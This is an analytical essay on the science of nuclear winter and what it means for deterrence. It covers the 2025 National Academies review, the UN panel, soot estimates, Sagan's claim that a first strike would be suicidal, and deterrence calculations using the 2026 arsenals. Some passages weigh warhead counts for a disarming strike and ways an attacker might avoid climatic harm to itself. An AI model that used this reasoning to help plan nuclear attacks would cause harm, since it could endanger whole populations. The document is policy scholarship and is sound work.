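Congress asked for an independent review in 2020, and a National Academies committee published it in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The report gives no verdict on nuclear winter. The committee ran no models and did not predict the results of any particular war, and Congress had excluded radioactive fallout from its task.

The National Academies committee instead proposed four scenarios for future studies to model: a strategic exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, a war with 400 warheads, a war between regional powers with 150, and a single explosion. The committee based these numbers on current stockpiles and assumed that a country would fire about half of its weapons and keep the rest in reserve against other enemies. Some earlier studies had assumed that countries would fire everything. The committee also expected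 a military strategy to favour targets outside cities, which would usually mean less fuel and less soot. Both points make the 150 Tg war less plausible, because it requires 4,400 warheads and many burning cities.

The committee considered climate models relatively reliable and found the largest gaps before and after the climate step. On fires, its main concerns were these:

- Nobody has good data on how much burnable material modern cities contain, and the fires of the Second World War may be a poor guide because building materials and safety standards have changed.
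- A blast wave can put out flames as well as start them, and rubble burns differently from standing buildings.
- City smoke contains black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly, and other organic material. The proportions affect how far the smoke rises and how long it lasts, but they are highly uncertain.
- Rain and snow would remove some of the smoke on its way up, and current models handle this poorly.

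Researchers have studied slow warming far more than sudden cooling, so they know little about how crops, livestock and fisheries would respond to an abrupt chill. Trade, panic and government decisions are harder still to predict. The committee said that uncertainty accumulates along the whole chain of effects and recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

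According to the notice for Toon's October lecture at Stanford, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), no US federal agency has developed a research programme on nuclear winter, and nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings. Such measurements would cost little compared with the weapons and would bear directly on the Los Alamos dispute.

### The United Nations panel and the newest papers

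The United Nations last studied the subject in 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up an Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. Its mandate covers climate, radiation, health, farming and the world economy over days, weeks and decades, so it can consider fallout, which the American committee could not. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the plan. China voted for it, and the United States abstained along with most of the other nuclear-armed states.

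The Secretary-General appointed the panel's 21 members in July 2025, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*. They include people from both sides of the scientific dispute. Georgiy Stenchikov helped run the first three-dimensional simulation in Moscow in 1983 and worked with Robock on the 2007 papers, while Manvendra Dubey is a senior scientist at Los Alamos. Zhao Wuwen comes from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Masao Tomonaga, a physician, survived the bombing of Nagasaki.

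The panel first met in New York in September 2025. Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, is the chair, Andrew Haines, a British public health researcher, is vice-chair, and Sébastien Philippe of Princeton is scientific secretary. The panel had twenty members by April 2026, the UN's disarmament chief told diplomats (Nakamitsu, 2026, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*). Its final report is due in 2027. It has not yet published any findings on the climate. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) still described the panel's assessment as under way.

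Much of the newest modelling concerns the damage that hot soot in the stratosphere does to the ozone layer. In May 2026, Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented results in Vienna suggesting that a fairly small war between India and Pakistan could do as much damage to ozone as a larger one between the United States and Russia (Le Page, 2026, *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*). The location matters because a war nearer the equator puts smoke where air circulation can carry it around the world.

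*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates the resulting skin cancer deaths in the United States, Russia and China. Even the 5 Tg war causes thousands of extra deaths there, and they continue for a century because exposure to ultraviolet light raises a person's risk for life. The harm to these countries, which took no part in the war, is real but tiny compared with the famine estimates. The study uses simulations that assume 5 or 150 Tg of soot, so it cannot help settle how much soot would rise.

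### What decides whether an attacker suffers

Scientists on both sides accept that several teragrams of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole Earth for years. Los Alamos researchers got roughly the same cooling as Robock when they started with the same amount of soot at the same height. Farming in the north would almost certainly suffer most. The serious disagreements are about how many warheads would fall on cities, how much would burn there and how much of the smoke would reach the stratosphere.

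These disagreements can greatly change the estimated amount of soot. In Xia's largest war, 4,400 warheads produce 150 Tg of soot, or about 0.034 Tg each. At that rate, the 2,000 warheads in the National Academies' largest scenario would produce roughly 68 Tg. If only half of them fell on cities and the rest burned little, the total would be about 34 Tg.

| Assumption | Soot above the weather |
|---|---|
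| 4,400 warheads, as in Xia's largest war | 150 Tg |
| 2,000 warheads, all on similar targets | 68 Tg |
| 2,000 warheads, half of them on cities | 34 Tg |
| The same, but a tenth as much of the soot rises | 3.4 Tg |

The scaling is crude. The first warheads would probably hit the most built-up places, so halving the number of warheads should cut the soot by less than half.

The last step matters most, though. With 34 Tg of soot, the United States and Russia would lose more food than in the simulated 27 Tg war, which cut calories in the six northern nuclear powers by 30 to 86 percent. With 3.4 Tg, the cooling would be smaller than in the simulated 100-bomb war, and a country with as much farmland as the United States could probably feed itself through several bad harvests. Reasonable assumptions about warheads and targets only partly reduce the danger, but the Los Alamos result would remove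 most of it if it held for dense cities as well as suburbs.

In between, at perhaps 10 to 40 Tg, the outcome for an attacker would depend heavily on food policy. Americans feed much of their maize to animals or turn it into fuel, and a government that moved quickly could divert it to people. Climate models cannot predict whether the government would have working railways, enough diesel and public order in the first winter.

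## Would a first strike destroy the attacker even without retaliation?

In *Foreign Affairs*, Carl Sagan argued that a surprise attack big enough to disarm the United States or the Soviet Union would amount to suicide for the country that launched it, "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate". In the notation used earlier, he was claiming that *H*, the harm an attacker's strikes do to its own climate and harvests, is larger than *G*, what it hopes to gain. The attack would then be a mistake even if *p*, the chance of retaliation, were zero.

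### Sagan's argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. A disabling strike on the other side's land-based forces takes between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads.
2. Severe climatic effects begin at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads.
3. Winds bring the cold and darkness to the attacker within about ten days.
4. The attacker's farming then collapses, whatever the victim does.

Sagan calculated the number of warheads by counting targets. The United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400. Each also had at least several dozen bomber bases, submarine ports, command centres and similar sites. To be fairly sure of destroying a target, an attacker would aim two or three warheads at it. This gives a range from 2,200 warheads (two for each of some 1,100 American targets) to 4,500 (three for each of some 1,500 Soviet targets).

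He did not expect such a strike to work. Perhaps 10 to 40 percent of the silos would survive, along with most of the submarines at sea and the bombers already in the air, and the victim might fire the remaining weapons at cities. A tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal is 500 warheads, which he thought enough to cause a climatic catastrophe. An attacker could still hope that its own remaining weapons would frighten the victim into surrender. But if the climatic argument is right, the attacker would suffer the climatic effects of its own strike even if the victim surrendered.

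Sagan compared the world's arsenals to the doomsday machine of strategic theory, which deters only people who know that it exists. He expected leaders to learn of the new findings and be less tempted to strike first. But American strategists have long ignored nuclear winter on purpose, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (2023). An attacker who ignored the danger would suffer just as much from it but would not be deterred.

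### What a strike on silos would put in the air

The weak point is the comparison between the number of warheads in a first strike and the threshold for nuclear winter. Sagan's range of 500 to 2,000 warheads merges his separate estimates for explosions over cities and on the ground at silos. A strike on silos should be compared with the silo estimate, which was 2,000 to 3,000. By that estimate, the smallest disabling strike only just reaches the threshold, though it seemed well above it when compared with the merged range.

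Warhead yield also matters. The TTAPS group's 3,000-megaton attack on military forces used warheads averaging 1.3 megatons, well above the half-megaton typical of the time. At 25,000 tons of fine dust per megaton, the attack would still lift only 75 million tons, somewhat less than Sagan's threshold of 100 million.

The group also ran a harsher version, in which 700 warheads of 5 to 10 megatons all exploded on the ground and each megaton lifted 150,000 tons of dust. The total was 750 million tons, ten times as much as in the milder version, from less than a third as many explosions. A planner therefore could not predict the dust well from the number of warheads alone.

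Dust alone is also unlikely to cool the Earth as much as TTAPS calculated. TTAPS found cooling of 7 to 10 °C in its runs without smoke. Levi and Rothman, writing in Physics Today (1985), made a rough comparison between the dust from a large war and the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, and expected the Northern Hemisphere to cool by about 1 °C on average over a year.

A cooling of 1 °C is still serious. Pearce and Denkenberger (2018) report in *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* that after Tambora erupted, New England had frost in every month of 1816. The price of grain soared, farmers sold animals they could not feed, and many families left for the Midwest. But the crisis was short, and the United States survived it with far less farmland than it has today and no railways.

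Sagan answered that a real attack would also start fires. Many American silos stand among farmland and brush, and other military targets, especially in Europe and Asia, are close enough to forests or cities for strikes on them to set off large fires. This is a fair objection to the dust-only calculation, but it makes the answer depend on how many built-up areas would catch fire.

If 100 of the targets lay in cities, their fires would produce roughly 3.4 Tg of soot at the rate in Xia's largest war, about 0.034 Tg per warhead. Counting targets makes more sense than counting warheads because a second warhead on the same airfield mostly burns ground that has already burned. Joyce Penner made a similar criticism of early smoke estimates in her 1986 review, according to a column in Science Musings (1986). She added that some of the estimates didn't account for the location of targets such as airports,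 which tend to lie at the edge of a city, where there is less to burn.

That 3.4 Tg is less than the 5 Tg in the 100-bomb war between India and Pakistan. It would take nearly 800 separate city fires to reach 27 Tg, the amount that reduced the northern nuclear powers' calories by at least 30 percent in simulations. A strike confined to silos, with a limited number of fires at other bases, would therefore probably give the attacker several poor harvests. That would be serious harm, but calling it national suicide goes beyond the evidence. The newer climate studies do not support the claim, since they model soot from cities and industrial areas, and Robock and colleagues write that the size of the effects depends on the targets.

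### Ways round the argument

Strategists soon looked for kinds of nuclear war that would not rebound on the attacker. Sagan had anticipated several of them.

An attacker might try to stay below the threshold. Sagan accepted that a war could destroy 10 or 20 cities, or 100 silos, without severe climatic effects. The attacker might also hope that the victim would hold back for fear of causing a nuclear winter by retaliating. Sagan thought this strategy far too uncertain to rely on. The superpowers had so many essential targets that an attack reliably below the threshold would leave much of the victim's force untouched, and the victim might retaliate in kind to discourage further attacks. It could also wait several months for the smoke to fall and then retaliate massively, which would make the winter longer but less severe.

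Much depends on whether a small nuclear war would stay small. SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* reviewed the disagreement among strategists and concluded that nobody could settle it. American war games don't seem to help much. A columnist for The Cipher Brief had heard that they usually end soon after one side uses a nuclear weapon, because no one is prepared to say where the exchanges would lead or how to stop them.

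Another possibility was to change the weapons. The warhead of the Pershing II missile could reportedly land within about 40 metres of its target, and engineers were developing warheads that burrow into the ground before they explode. Sagan noted that a one-kiloton explosion 2 or 3 metres down would dig a crater about 60 metres across. Accurate burrowing warheads of 1 to 10 kilotons could therefore destroy even very hard silos and underground command posts. Because these warheads would start few fires and lift little dust into the stratosphere, Sagan conceded that several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter.

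Sagan replied that such a warhead would be "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon". A government that built thousands of them would appear to be preparing a disarming attack that wouldn't harm its own climate, and its rival might respond by greatly expanding its missile defences. Surviving submarines could still retaliate with whatever warheads they carried. The changeover would also take years, and in the meantime there would be enough new weapons to alarm the other side and enough old ones to cause a nuclear winter. Sagan thought the superpowers could make the change more safely if they first cut the number of their larger warheads to below the threshold for nuclear winter, but those cuts would already be most of the disarmament he wanted.

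This reply is a persuasive argument against building the weapons, but it does not support the claim that a first strike must be suicidal. It includes the concession that an attacker with the right warheads could avoid the climatic damage.

In a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the military, Philip Romero (1984) left the science aside and asked how strategy would change if leaders took nuclear winter seriously. He expected planners at first to stop assigning reserve forces to attack cities directly and to make each phase of a campaign much smaller, so a war might last longer. In the long run, low-yield warheads that penetrate the earth could make it possible to fight a nuclear war without causing a nuclear winter. He thought most of these changes were already under way for other reasons and that concern about nuclear winter might only speed them up.

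He also expected both sides to move their forces to take advantage of the climatic effects. Sagan had described an extreme example, in which a government puts its missile silos in cities and forests so that even a barely adequate attack on them would cause a catastrophe. This would make a first strike suicidal again, but it would also turn the country's own cities into targets. Sagan thought governments would probably reject the idea.

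Altfeld and Cimbala (1985) addressed the same problem for an army readership in *Targeting for Nuclear Winter*, which they called a speculative essay. In another RAND paper, *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, Gertler (1985) suggested that the superpowers might have to rely more on advanced conventional weapons and on enhanced-radiation weapons, which kill more by radiation and less by blast and heat.

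A leading American strategist, whom Sagan did not name, had publicly proposed a treaty banning warheads above 300 or 400 kilotons and forbidding the targeting of cities. Sagan replied that smaller warheads would protect the ozone layer but would not reduce the smoke. He also said the ban on targeting cities could not be verified, because a missile's owner could change its coordinates back an hour after inspectors checked them. He allowed that even an unverifiable promise might have some merit if both sides saw that burning cities was against their own interests.

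An attacker could also choose when to strike. Penner pointed out in 1986 that a war in winter would do less damage to farming, especially if both sides avoided fuel stores. Timing would help less in newer models, because soot stays in the stratosphere for years and a January attack would also damage harvests in the following summers. The attacker could instead store food in advance, mainly grain if it expected only cold and poor harvests. Sagan dismissed the usual shelters, which held supplies for a week or two, and warned that a large government shelter programme might itself be destabilising, but he was writing about protection from a two-sided war.

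Missile defence, by contrast, can't reduce *H* at all, because even a perfect shield against the victim's missiles wouldn't stop the smoke from the attacker's own strikes.

### Self-assured destruction

Robock and Toon (2012), in *Self-assured destruction*, revived Sagan's conclusion with newer climate models. They argued that the United States and Russia could still produce a nuclear winter after the reductions planned under the New START treaty, so an attack by either side "could be suicidal". Robock has since called this SAD, in contrast to MAD (mutual assured destruction). The idea is still current, and William Faulkner includes it among four positions on nuclear winter and strategy in *Long-Term Consequences and Strategic Reasoning*, his slides for a British Pugwash talk.

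Robock and Toon have better evidence than Sagan had that large amounts of soot would cause a long winter, but their evidence concerns wars in which both sides fire. Robock's *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict* attributes 50 Tg of soot to a war with a third of the American and Russian arsenals of 2007, and 150 Tg to a war with all of them. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) describes one of the underlying scenarios, in which the United States aims 1,100 weapons at Russia and another 1,100 at China. Those 2,200 weapons are half the number in the 150 Tg war, so at the same amount of soot per weapon they would produce about 75 Tg. If that soot reached the stratosphere, it would be more than enough to cause a disastrous famine in the United States, even if neither Russia nor China retaliated.

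However, no government would attack cities in the hope of escaping retaliation, because burning them would not destroy missiles in distant silos or submarines at sea. An attack on silos might conceivably disarm the victim, but it would make far less smoke than burning cities would. The phrase "suicide without retaliation" therefore fits an attack on cities, which would almost certainly meet with retaliation, much better than it fits the disarming strike Sagan had in mind.

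The argument is strongest for real war plans, which combine different kinds of target. A large strike on Russia or the United States would include headquarters, ports, airfields and perhaps arms factories, many of them in or near cities. The attacker could not know in advance how many would burn. It would face all the uncertainties that the National Academies committee listed, and its own food supply would be at risk.

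### How much would the attacker lose?

Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger tried to quantify the attacker's losses. They looked for the largest arsenal that a country could use without unacceptable harm to itself, and made almost every assumption in the attacker's favour, including that all the weapons hit their targets, nobody retaliates, and no fallout harms the attacker. For the detailed case they chose the United States, which is rich and has enough farmland to feed itself without trade.

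The study used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The inputs included the amount of material that could burn, the share of it that becomes soot (1 to 4 percent), the share of soot lost to black rain (10 to 25 percent) and the loss of farm output for each degree of cooling (5 to 50 percent). In the simulation, the United States began with food stores equal to 1.5 to 5 years of consumption, and its people switched to a nearly vegan diet.

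Pearce and Denkenberger assumed that an attacker would hit the most crowded places first, so that the soot grows only with the square root of the number of weapons:

soot ≈ 30 Tg × √(number of weapons / 7,000).

| Weapons used abroad | Soot | Expected deaths from starvation in the United States | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 30 Tg | 5 million | About 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 12 Tg | 140,000 | About 0.04% |
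| 100 | 4 Tg | None | None |

The death tolls are averages over all the runs, so the 5 million combines some chance that nobody starves with some chance of a far higher toll. They are also low estimates, because the simulated government gives no food to people who would eventually starve, which leaves more for everyone else. In reality, people would share food, steal it and fight over it.

Even with 100 weapons and no American deaths, the pair expected grain prices to triple and about 5 percent of Americans to have great difficulty getting enough to eat. The United States would spend more than 12 trillion extra dollars on food over a decade. They concluded that using more than 100 weapons would be against any country's interests, so owning more did not appear rational. They judged 100 enough for deterrence, since that many would kill an estimated 34 million people in China, the most populous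 target they considered.

These results suggest that a first strike would gravely harm the attacker, but not that it would be suicidal. The deaths of 140,000 Americans would be a catastrophe, with nearly 50 times the toll of the September 11, 2001 attacks, but the country would survive, and a ruthless or desperate leader might accept the loss. Pearce and Denkenberger set their limit at serious economic disruption and hunger for a significant part of the population, not at national collapse.

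They give far worse figures for most other nuclear powers. If trade and industry broke down and food production fell by 10 percent, about 80 percent of Israelis, 70 percent of Chinese, 60 percent of Britons and half of all Indians and Pakistanis would die. But most of these deaths come from the breakdown. If trade and industry broke down but food production didn't fall, the figures would be only 10 percentage points lower for China, Britain, India and Pakistan, and the same for Israel. Climate models can't show whether 100 explosions in another country would shut down industry in Britain, because that depends on supply chains.

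Pearce and Denkenberger may have greatly underestimated the amount of soot. They mention an earlier estimate that the 144 warheads on one American submarine, at 100 kilotons each, could produce about 23 Tg, which is most of what their own formula gives for 7,000 weapons. If that estimate is more accurate, an attack on cities with a few hundred weapons might do the United States more harm than they estimate in their worst case.

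They also assumed that every weapon was aimed to kill as many people as possible. They conceded that an attack on nuclear forces would harm the attacker less, but argued that it would also deter less. That may be true, but their estimates still do not apply to a disarming first strike.

### The arsenals of 2026

Sagan wrote when the superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads and close to 50,000 nuclear weapons in all. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, give these estimates for January 2026:

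| Country | Warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces | Usable stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 |
| China | 34 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 |

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have more than the 100 warheads that Pearce and Denkenberger would allow. The United States and Russia have enough to burn a great many cities. If the United States fired all 1,770 of its deployed warheads at cities, the square-root formula gives about 15 Tg of soot, and the rate in the largest war Xia modeled gives about 60 Tg. Both figures would fall sharply if city smoke stayed as low in the atmosphere as it did in the Los Alamos simulation.

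A strike on silos has changed more than an attack on cities. The United States now has 400 land-based missiles, each with one warhead. If an attacker added 50 other targets and followed Sagan's rule of two or three warheads per target, a disabling strike would take 900 to 1,350 warheads, or half to three-quarters of Russia's deployed force. That is still within Sagan's general range for the threshold, but well below the 2,000 to 3,000 he gave for powerful explosions at silos.

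The dust would be below his threshold too. If every warhead yielded 455 kilotons, the largest yield on any American missile, the strike would total between 410 and 614 megatons. It would lift 10 to 15 million tons of fine dust at the lower TTAPS rate, and 61 to 92 million at the higher rate. All of these figures are under 100 million tons, and fireballs of this size only partly enter the stratosphere.

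Sagan foresaw part of this problem. He warned that as arsenals shrank, a strike below the threshold would at some stage be able to destroy almost all of a country's silos. He proposed that each side keep a retaliatory force that could survive an attack, and thought each country might even benefit from helping the other build one. The United States has such a force in its submarines, which carry about 970 deployed warheads. McNamara had thought 400 weapons enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a society, though he had larger warheads in mind. An attacker who destroyed every American silo would still risk retaliation from the submarines, with or without a nuclear winter.

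A first strike on China would be closer to the kind that Sagan thought an attacker could keep below the threshold. The US Defense Department reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Attacking 100 silos with two or three warheads each would take only 200 to 300 warheads. China's mobile missiles and submarines would again be the main reason not to attack.

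Weapons have also moved in the direction Romero expected. The American B61-12 bomb can penetrate the ground, and its yield can be set as low as 0.3 kilotons. About 25 submarine warheads have a yield of 8 kilotons. There are too few of these weapons for a disarming strike, and bombs dropped from aircraft arrive too slowly for a surprise attack on missiles.

Greater accuracy probably matters more. Analysts quoted in Truthdig's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Racing* estimated that an upgrade of submarine warheads begun in 2009 roughly tripled the overall killing power of American ballistic missiles. They thought the upgrade was what one would expect from a country planning to win a nuclear war with a surprise first strike. Most American submarine warheads now have a yield of 90 kilotons, and 1,350 of them have a combined yield of about 120 megatons, a twenty-fifth of the total in the TTAPS attack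 on military forces.

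## Does a threat that would also destroy its maker still deter?

An attacker with accurate, low-yield warheads might avoid most of the climatic harm from its own strike. Fear of retaliation would then be the main thing holding it back. Nuclear winter would add to that fear, because smoke from the attacker's burning cities would ruin harvests that the explosions had spared. But the smoke would also reach the country that retaliated, which would weaken the fear by giving that country's leaders a new reason not to fire.

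### The two effects in one condition

To see both effects at once, divide the attacker's losses a little further than before. Let *s* be the climatic harm from the attacker's own strike (previously *H*), *L* the direct harm from retaliation, and *w* the climatic harm that retaliation adds, so that *L* + *w* replaces the earlier *D*. As before, *p* is the chance of retaliation and *G* is the attacker's gain. A calculating attacker holds back when

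*s* + *p*(*L* + *w*) > *G*.

All five quantities are the attacker's own estimates, as James Scouras, Lauren Ice and Megan Proper stress in their Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory essay on nuclear winter and strategy. The truth about nuclear winter affects deterrence only through what leaders believe, though it could matter directly in a war.

Suppose *G* is 30 and *L* is 100, in any unit of harm, and nuclear winter would add another 100 to the harm from retaliation. The table gives the attacker's expected loss.

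| Chance of retaliation | No nuclear winter | *w* = 100, *s* = 0 | *w* = 100, *s* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 160 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Before anyone knew of nuclear winter, an attacker who put *p*, the chance of retaliation, at 0.8 expected to lose 80. If *p* stayed at 0.8, nuclear winter would double that loss to 160. If the victim's fear of nuclear winter lowers *p* to 0.3, the expected loss is 60, so deterrence is weaker than before the discovery but still holds. Deterrence fails if *p* falls below 0.15, the point at which the expected loss equals the attacker's gain of 30. At 0.1, for example, the expected loss is only 20.

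With these numbers, nuclear winter strengthens deterrence only if *p* stays above 0.4, half its original value. More generally, *p* must stay above *L*/(*L* + *w*) times its original value. The more severe the winter, the more a loss of nerve can lower *p* without weakening deterrence.

In the last column, the attacker loses 40 from the effects of its own strike. That is more than the 30 it hopes to gain, so attacking leaves it worse off even if retaliation is impossible. This is a simple case of Sagan's suicide argument, but it depends on *G* being small. If *G* is 70, the attacker is again deterred only if it believes that *p* is above 0.15. *G* can become very large in a crisis, because a government that expects an attack within hours counts the damage it hopes to prevent as a gain. It may also expect the enemy's strike to cause a nuclear winter anyway, in which case its own smoke seems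 to add less harm.

How far *p* falls probably depends on *s*. If the first strike burns hundreds of cities, the victim's people face famine whatever their leaders do, and each extra teragram of soot from retaliation adds less to it. In Xia's famine estimates, each extra teragram of soot between 16 and 37 Tg leaves about 56 million more people without food, but between 37 and 150 Tg the figure is only about 28 million. If the first strike hits only silos and raises little soot, the victim's retaliation would cause the famine. Fear of nuclear winter would thus restrain the victim most after a limited strike on military targets, whose smoke would also restrain the attacker least.

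Sagan had already considered an attacker who stays below the climatic threshold and counts on this fear. The US General Accounting Office (1986), which audits the government for Congress, pointed out that both sides would have to believe in the same threshold. Scientists have never been able to identify one, so the gamble would be reckless, but a leader might still take it.

### NATO and the American promise

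A fall in *p* weakens extended deterrence most. A Soviet tank invasion of West Germany would have put almost no smoke into the stratosphere, so *s* would have been zero and deterrence would have depended entirely on the American promise to use nuclear weapons first. Allies had doubted that promise for decades. According to HSG Focus' *Europe's New Nuclear Reality*, President Charles de Gaulle, who announced an independent French nuclear force in 1959, was deeply sceptical that the United States would risk a nuclear strike on its own territory for an ally.

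In a 1985 paper, described in detail in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023), the RAND analyst J. J. Gertler argued that nuclear winter would make allies doubt much more that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend Europe. Before nuclear winter was predicted, an American president could at least hope that a nuclear war in Europe would stay there. If the smoke would reach American farms, the president would have a reason to hold back even from a strike that brought no Soviet missiles in return. Gertler warned of an "unprecedented crisis of confidence within the NATO alliance" if the public came to accept this. The Soviet Union, with its stronger conventional forces, might invade, betting that the United States was too afraid of nuclear winter to respond.

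Nuclear winter could weaken deterrence if it made retaliation seem much less likely, even though it would make retaliation more harmful. Suppose Soviet leaders expected to gain 30 from an invasion and to suffer a harm of 100 if the United States responded with nuclear weapons. If they put the chance of that response at 0.4, their expected loss, the chance multiplied by the harm, would be 40, which is more than the gain. Nuclear winter raises the harm to 200, but if they now put the chance at 0.1, their expected loss falls to 20 and the invasion looks worthwhile.

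If the Soviet Union had used nuclear weapons in Europe first, however, staying out of the war would not have saved American harvests. Nuclear winter therefore gave the United States a stronger interest in preventing any war in Europe, which its allies had always wanted it to have. But once an invasion had begun, that interest would have been a reason not to fire the first nuclear weapon, so Gertler's worry about first use remains.

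Gertler also thought that the British or French arsenal could cause a nuclear winter by itself. If so, Europeans might decide that they didn't need the American guarantee, and people on both sides of the Atlantic might call for the United States to separate its strategic weapons from Europe's defence. The size of the effect is uncertain. France's present 290 usable warheads would produce about 10 Tg of soot at the rate per warhead in Xia's largest war, or about 46 Tg at the much higher rate that Pearce and Denkenberger mention for one American submarine. Soot of 10 Tg would cause bad harvests across the north, and 46 Tg would cause a famine. Either way, a French president would be threatening France's own food supply, and the threat would be most believable when France itself was under attack.

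Gertler also argued that "tactical" and "theater" weapons, the smaller ones meant for a battlefield or a single region, would no longer be a separate class, since any nuclear weapon could affect the whole world by starting a nuclear winter. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a few small explosions over tanks in open country would produce hardly any soot. The argument makes more sense as a point about escalation, since nobody could promise that the first small explosion would not lead to thousands of large ones.

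In his Harvard Crimson article *Really Cold War*, Alan Weiner reached almost the opposite conclusion. He agreed that nuclear winter destroyed the credibility of the American promise to use its larger weapons to defend Europe. But he argued that small battlefield weapons would stay below the threshold for nuclear winter, and that neither side would dare to escalate beyond them. NATO could therefore credibly threaten to use them against an invading army, without spending billions of dollars on conventional forces.

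This does make the threat more credible, but it also makes it much smaller. If fear of nuclear winter rules out escalation, Soviet leaders risk losing an army but not Moscow, so *L* and *w* shrink as *p* rises. Weiner's argument also depends on commanders on both sides knowing roughly where the threshold lies and trusting each other to stay below it while nuclear weapons explode around them. In 1986 the General Accounting Office reported that some people thought commanders could choose targets for battlefield weapons that avoided the climatic effects, while others expected any exchange to escalate uncontrollably and quickly.

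Gertler's remedies mostly aimed to raise *p* by reducing the damage. Gertler wanted the United States to rely more on conventional weapons, avoid striking cities and forests, and settle its policy in advance so that uncertainty would not delay a response. Gertler also wanted presidents to know what each detonation would probably do to the United States before giving the order. That last proposal is sensible, but it could just as easily lower *p*, since a president who sees an estimate of American hunger beside each option may well choose none of them.

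Reactions to nuclear winter tended to follow people's existing views. Rueter and Kalil (1991), in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, a review of the debate, found that hawks took it as support for limited nuclear options, new weapons and missile defence, while doves took it as support for mutual assured destruction, arms control or complete disarmament. In terms of the formula, the hawks were mainly trying to repair *p*, while many doves thought the larger harm made repair unnecessary.

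The same problem has returned in Europe. *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO* (Kamp, 2025) describes a debate about how credible the American nuclear umbrella has remained since Donald Trump took office. In a scenario from The Loop's *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?*, Russia uses one or a few low-yield weapons while seizing territory in the Baltic states. NATO must then either retaliate and begin a limited nuclear war, or back down and accept defeat. A Russian strike that small would have no noticeable effect on climate. Nuclear winter would affect NATO's decision only if NATO feared that retaliating might lead to a war large enough to cause it, and a Russian government could try to exploit that fear.

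### When only one side is afraid

Scouras, Ice and Proper distinguish cases in which neither side, both sides or only one side fears nuclear winter. The earlier numbers help to show why the difference matters. Let *s* be 40, and suppose that a victim who fears nuclear winter retaliates with a chance of 0.1, and one who ignores it with a chance of 0.8. Assume too that the attacker reads the victim correctly. The attacker's expected loss is then:

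| | Attacker ignores nuclear winter | Attacker fears nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|
| Victim ignores it | 80 | 200 |
| Victim fears it | 10 | 60 |

With a gain of 30, the attacker gains more than it expects to lose in only one of the four cases, when a government that ignores nuclear winter attacks a country that fears it. That government would expect to lose 10, while the fearful country would expect to lose 200 if it attacked. Fear of nuclear winter makes a country easier to deter and less able to deter others, which is why Scouras and colleagues conclude that each side benefits when only its rival worries about nuclear winter.

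The unafraid side could also take more risks in a crisis. In brinkmanship, each government keeps raising the danger of war, hoping the other will give way first. Fear of nuclear winter makes that tactic less attractive, so a government that thinks its rival is more afraid may push harder. Scouras and colleagues regard this disadvantage as a largely unspoken reason why American strategy has ignored nuclear winter. The other reason they give is that no country can do very much alone to prevent one.

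They maintain that fear weakens a country's deterrent only if its rival does not share the fear. This holds in the table, but it depends on *s*. If both sides are afraid but the attacker's strike would not harm its own climate, the bottom-right figure falls from 60 to 20, and attacking becomes worthwhile. Shared fear reliably protects both countries only when a first strike would itself endanger the climate, which an attack confined to silos might not do.

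Shared fear could also make smaller wars more likely. Scouras and colleagues expect this fear to reduce the risk of an all-out nuclear war, by an unknown amount. But leaders who believe that nobody would dare to escalate may worry less about using the first few nuclear weapons. The General Accounting Office reported a similar concern that conventional war could become more likely if both sides ruled out nuclear weapons altogether.

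If neither side worries about nuclear winter, which Scouras and colleagues take to be the present situation, the expected loss in the table is 80. That deters better than the 60 when both sides are afraid. But if fear is less paralysing and a frightened victim still has a 0.3 chance of retaliating, the expected loss under shared fear rises to 100, so shared fear deters better. Both countries would then be safer if both were afraid, yet each could improve its own position by appearing unconcerned, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither result counts the damage if deterrence fails. In that case, two governments that had ignored nuclear winter would be more likely to have war plans that caused one.

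The Soviet Union shows how hard it is to tell real fear from pretended fear. Its officials accepted nuclear winter at once and criticised Westerners who doubted it. Scouras and colleagues think this was mostly propaganda. If Western governments had accepted the theory too, it would have cast doubt on their willingness to use nuclear weapons to defend themselves and their allies, and made the planned deployment of American missiles in Europe harder to justify. American scientists complained that Soviet research was derivative and concentrated on the worst cases. There is also no record that Soviet officials changed or even questioned their nuclear policy.

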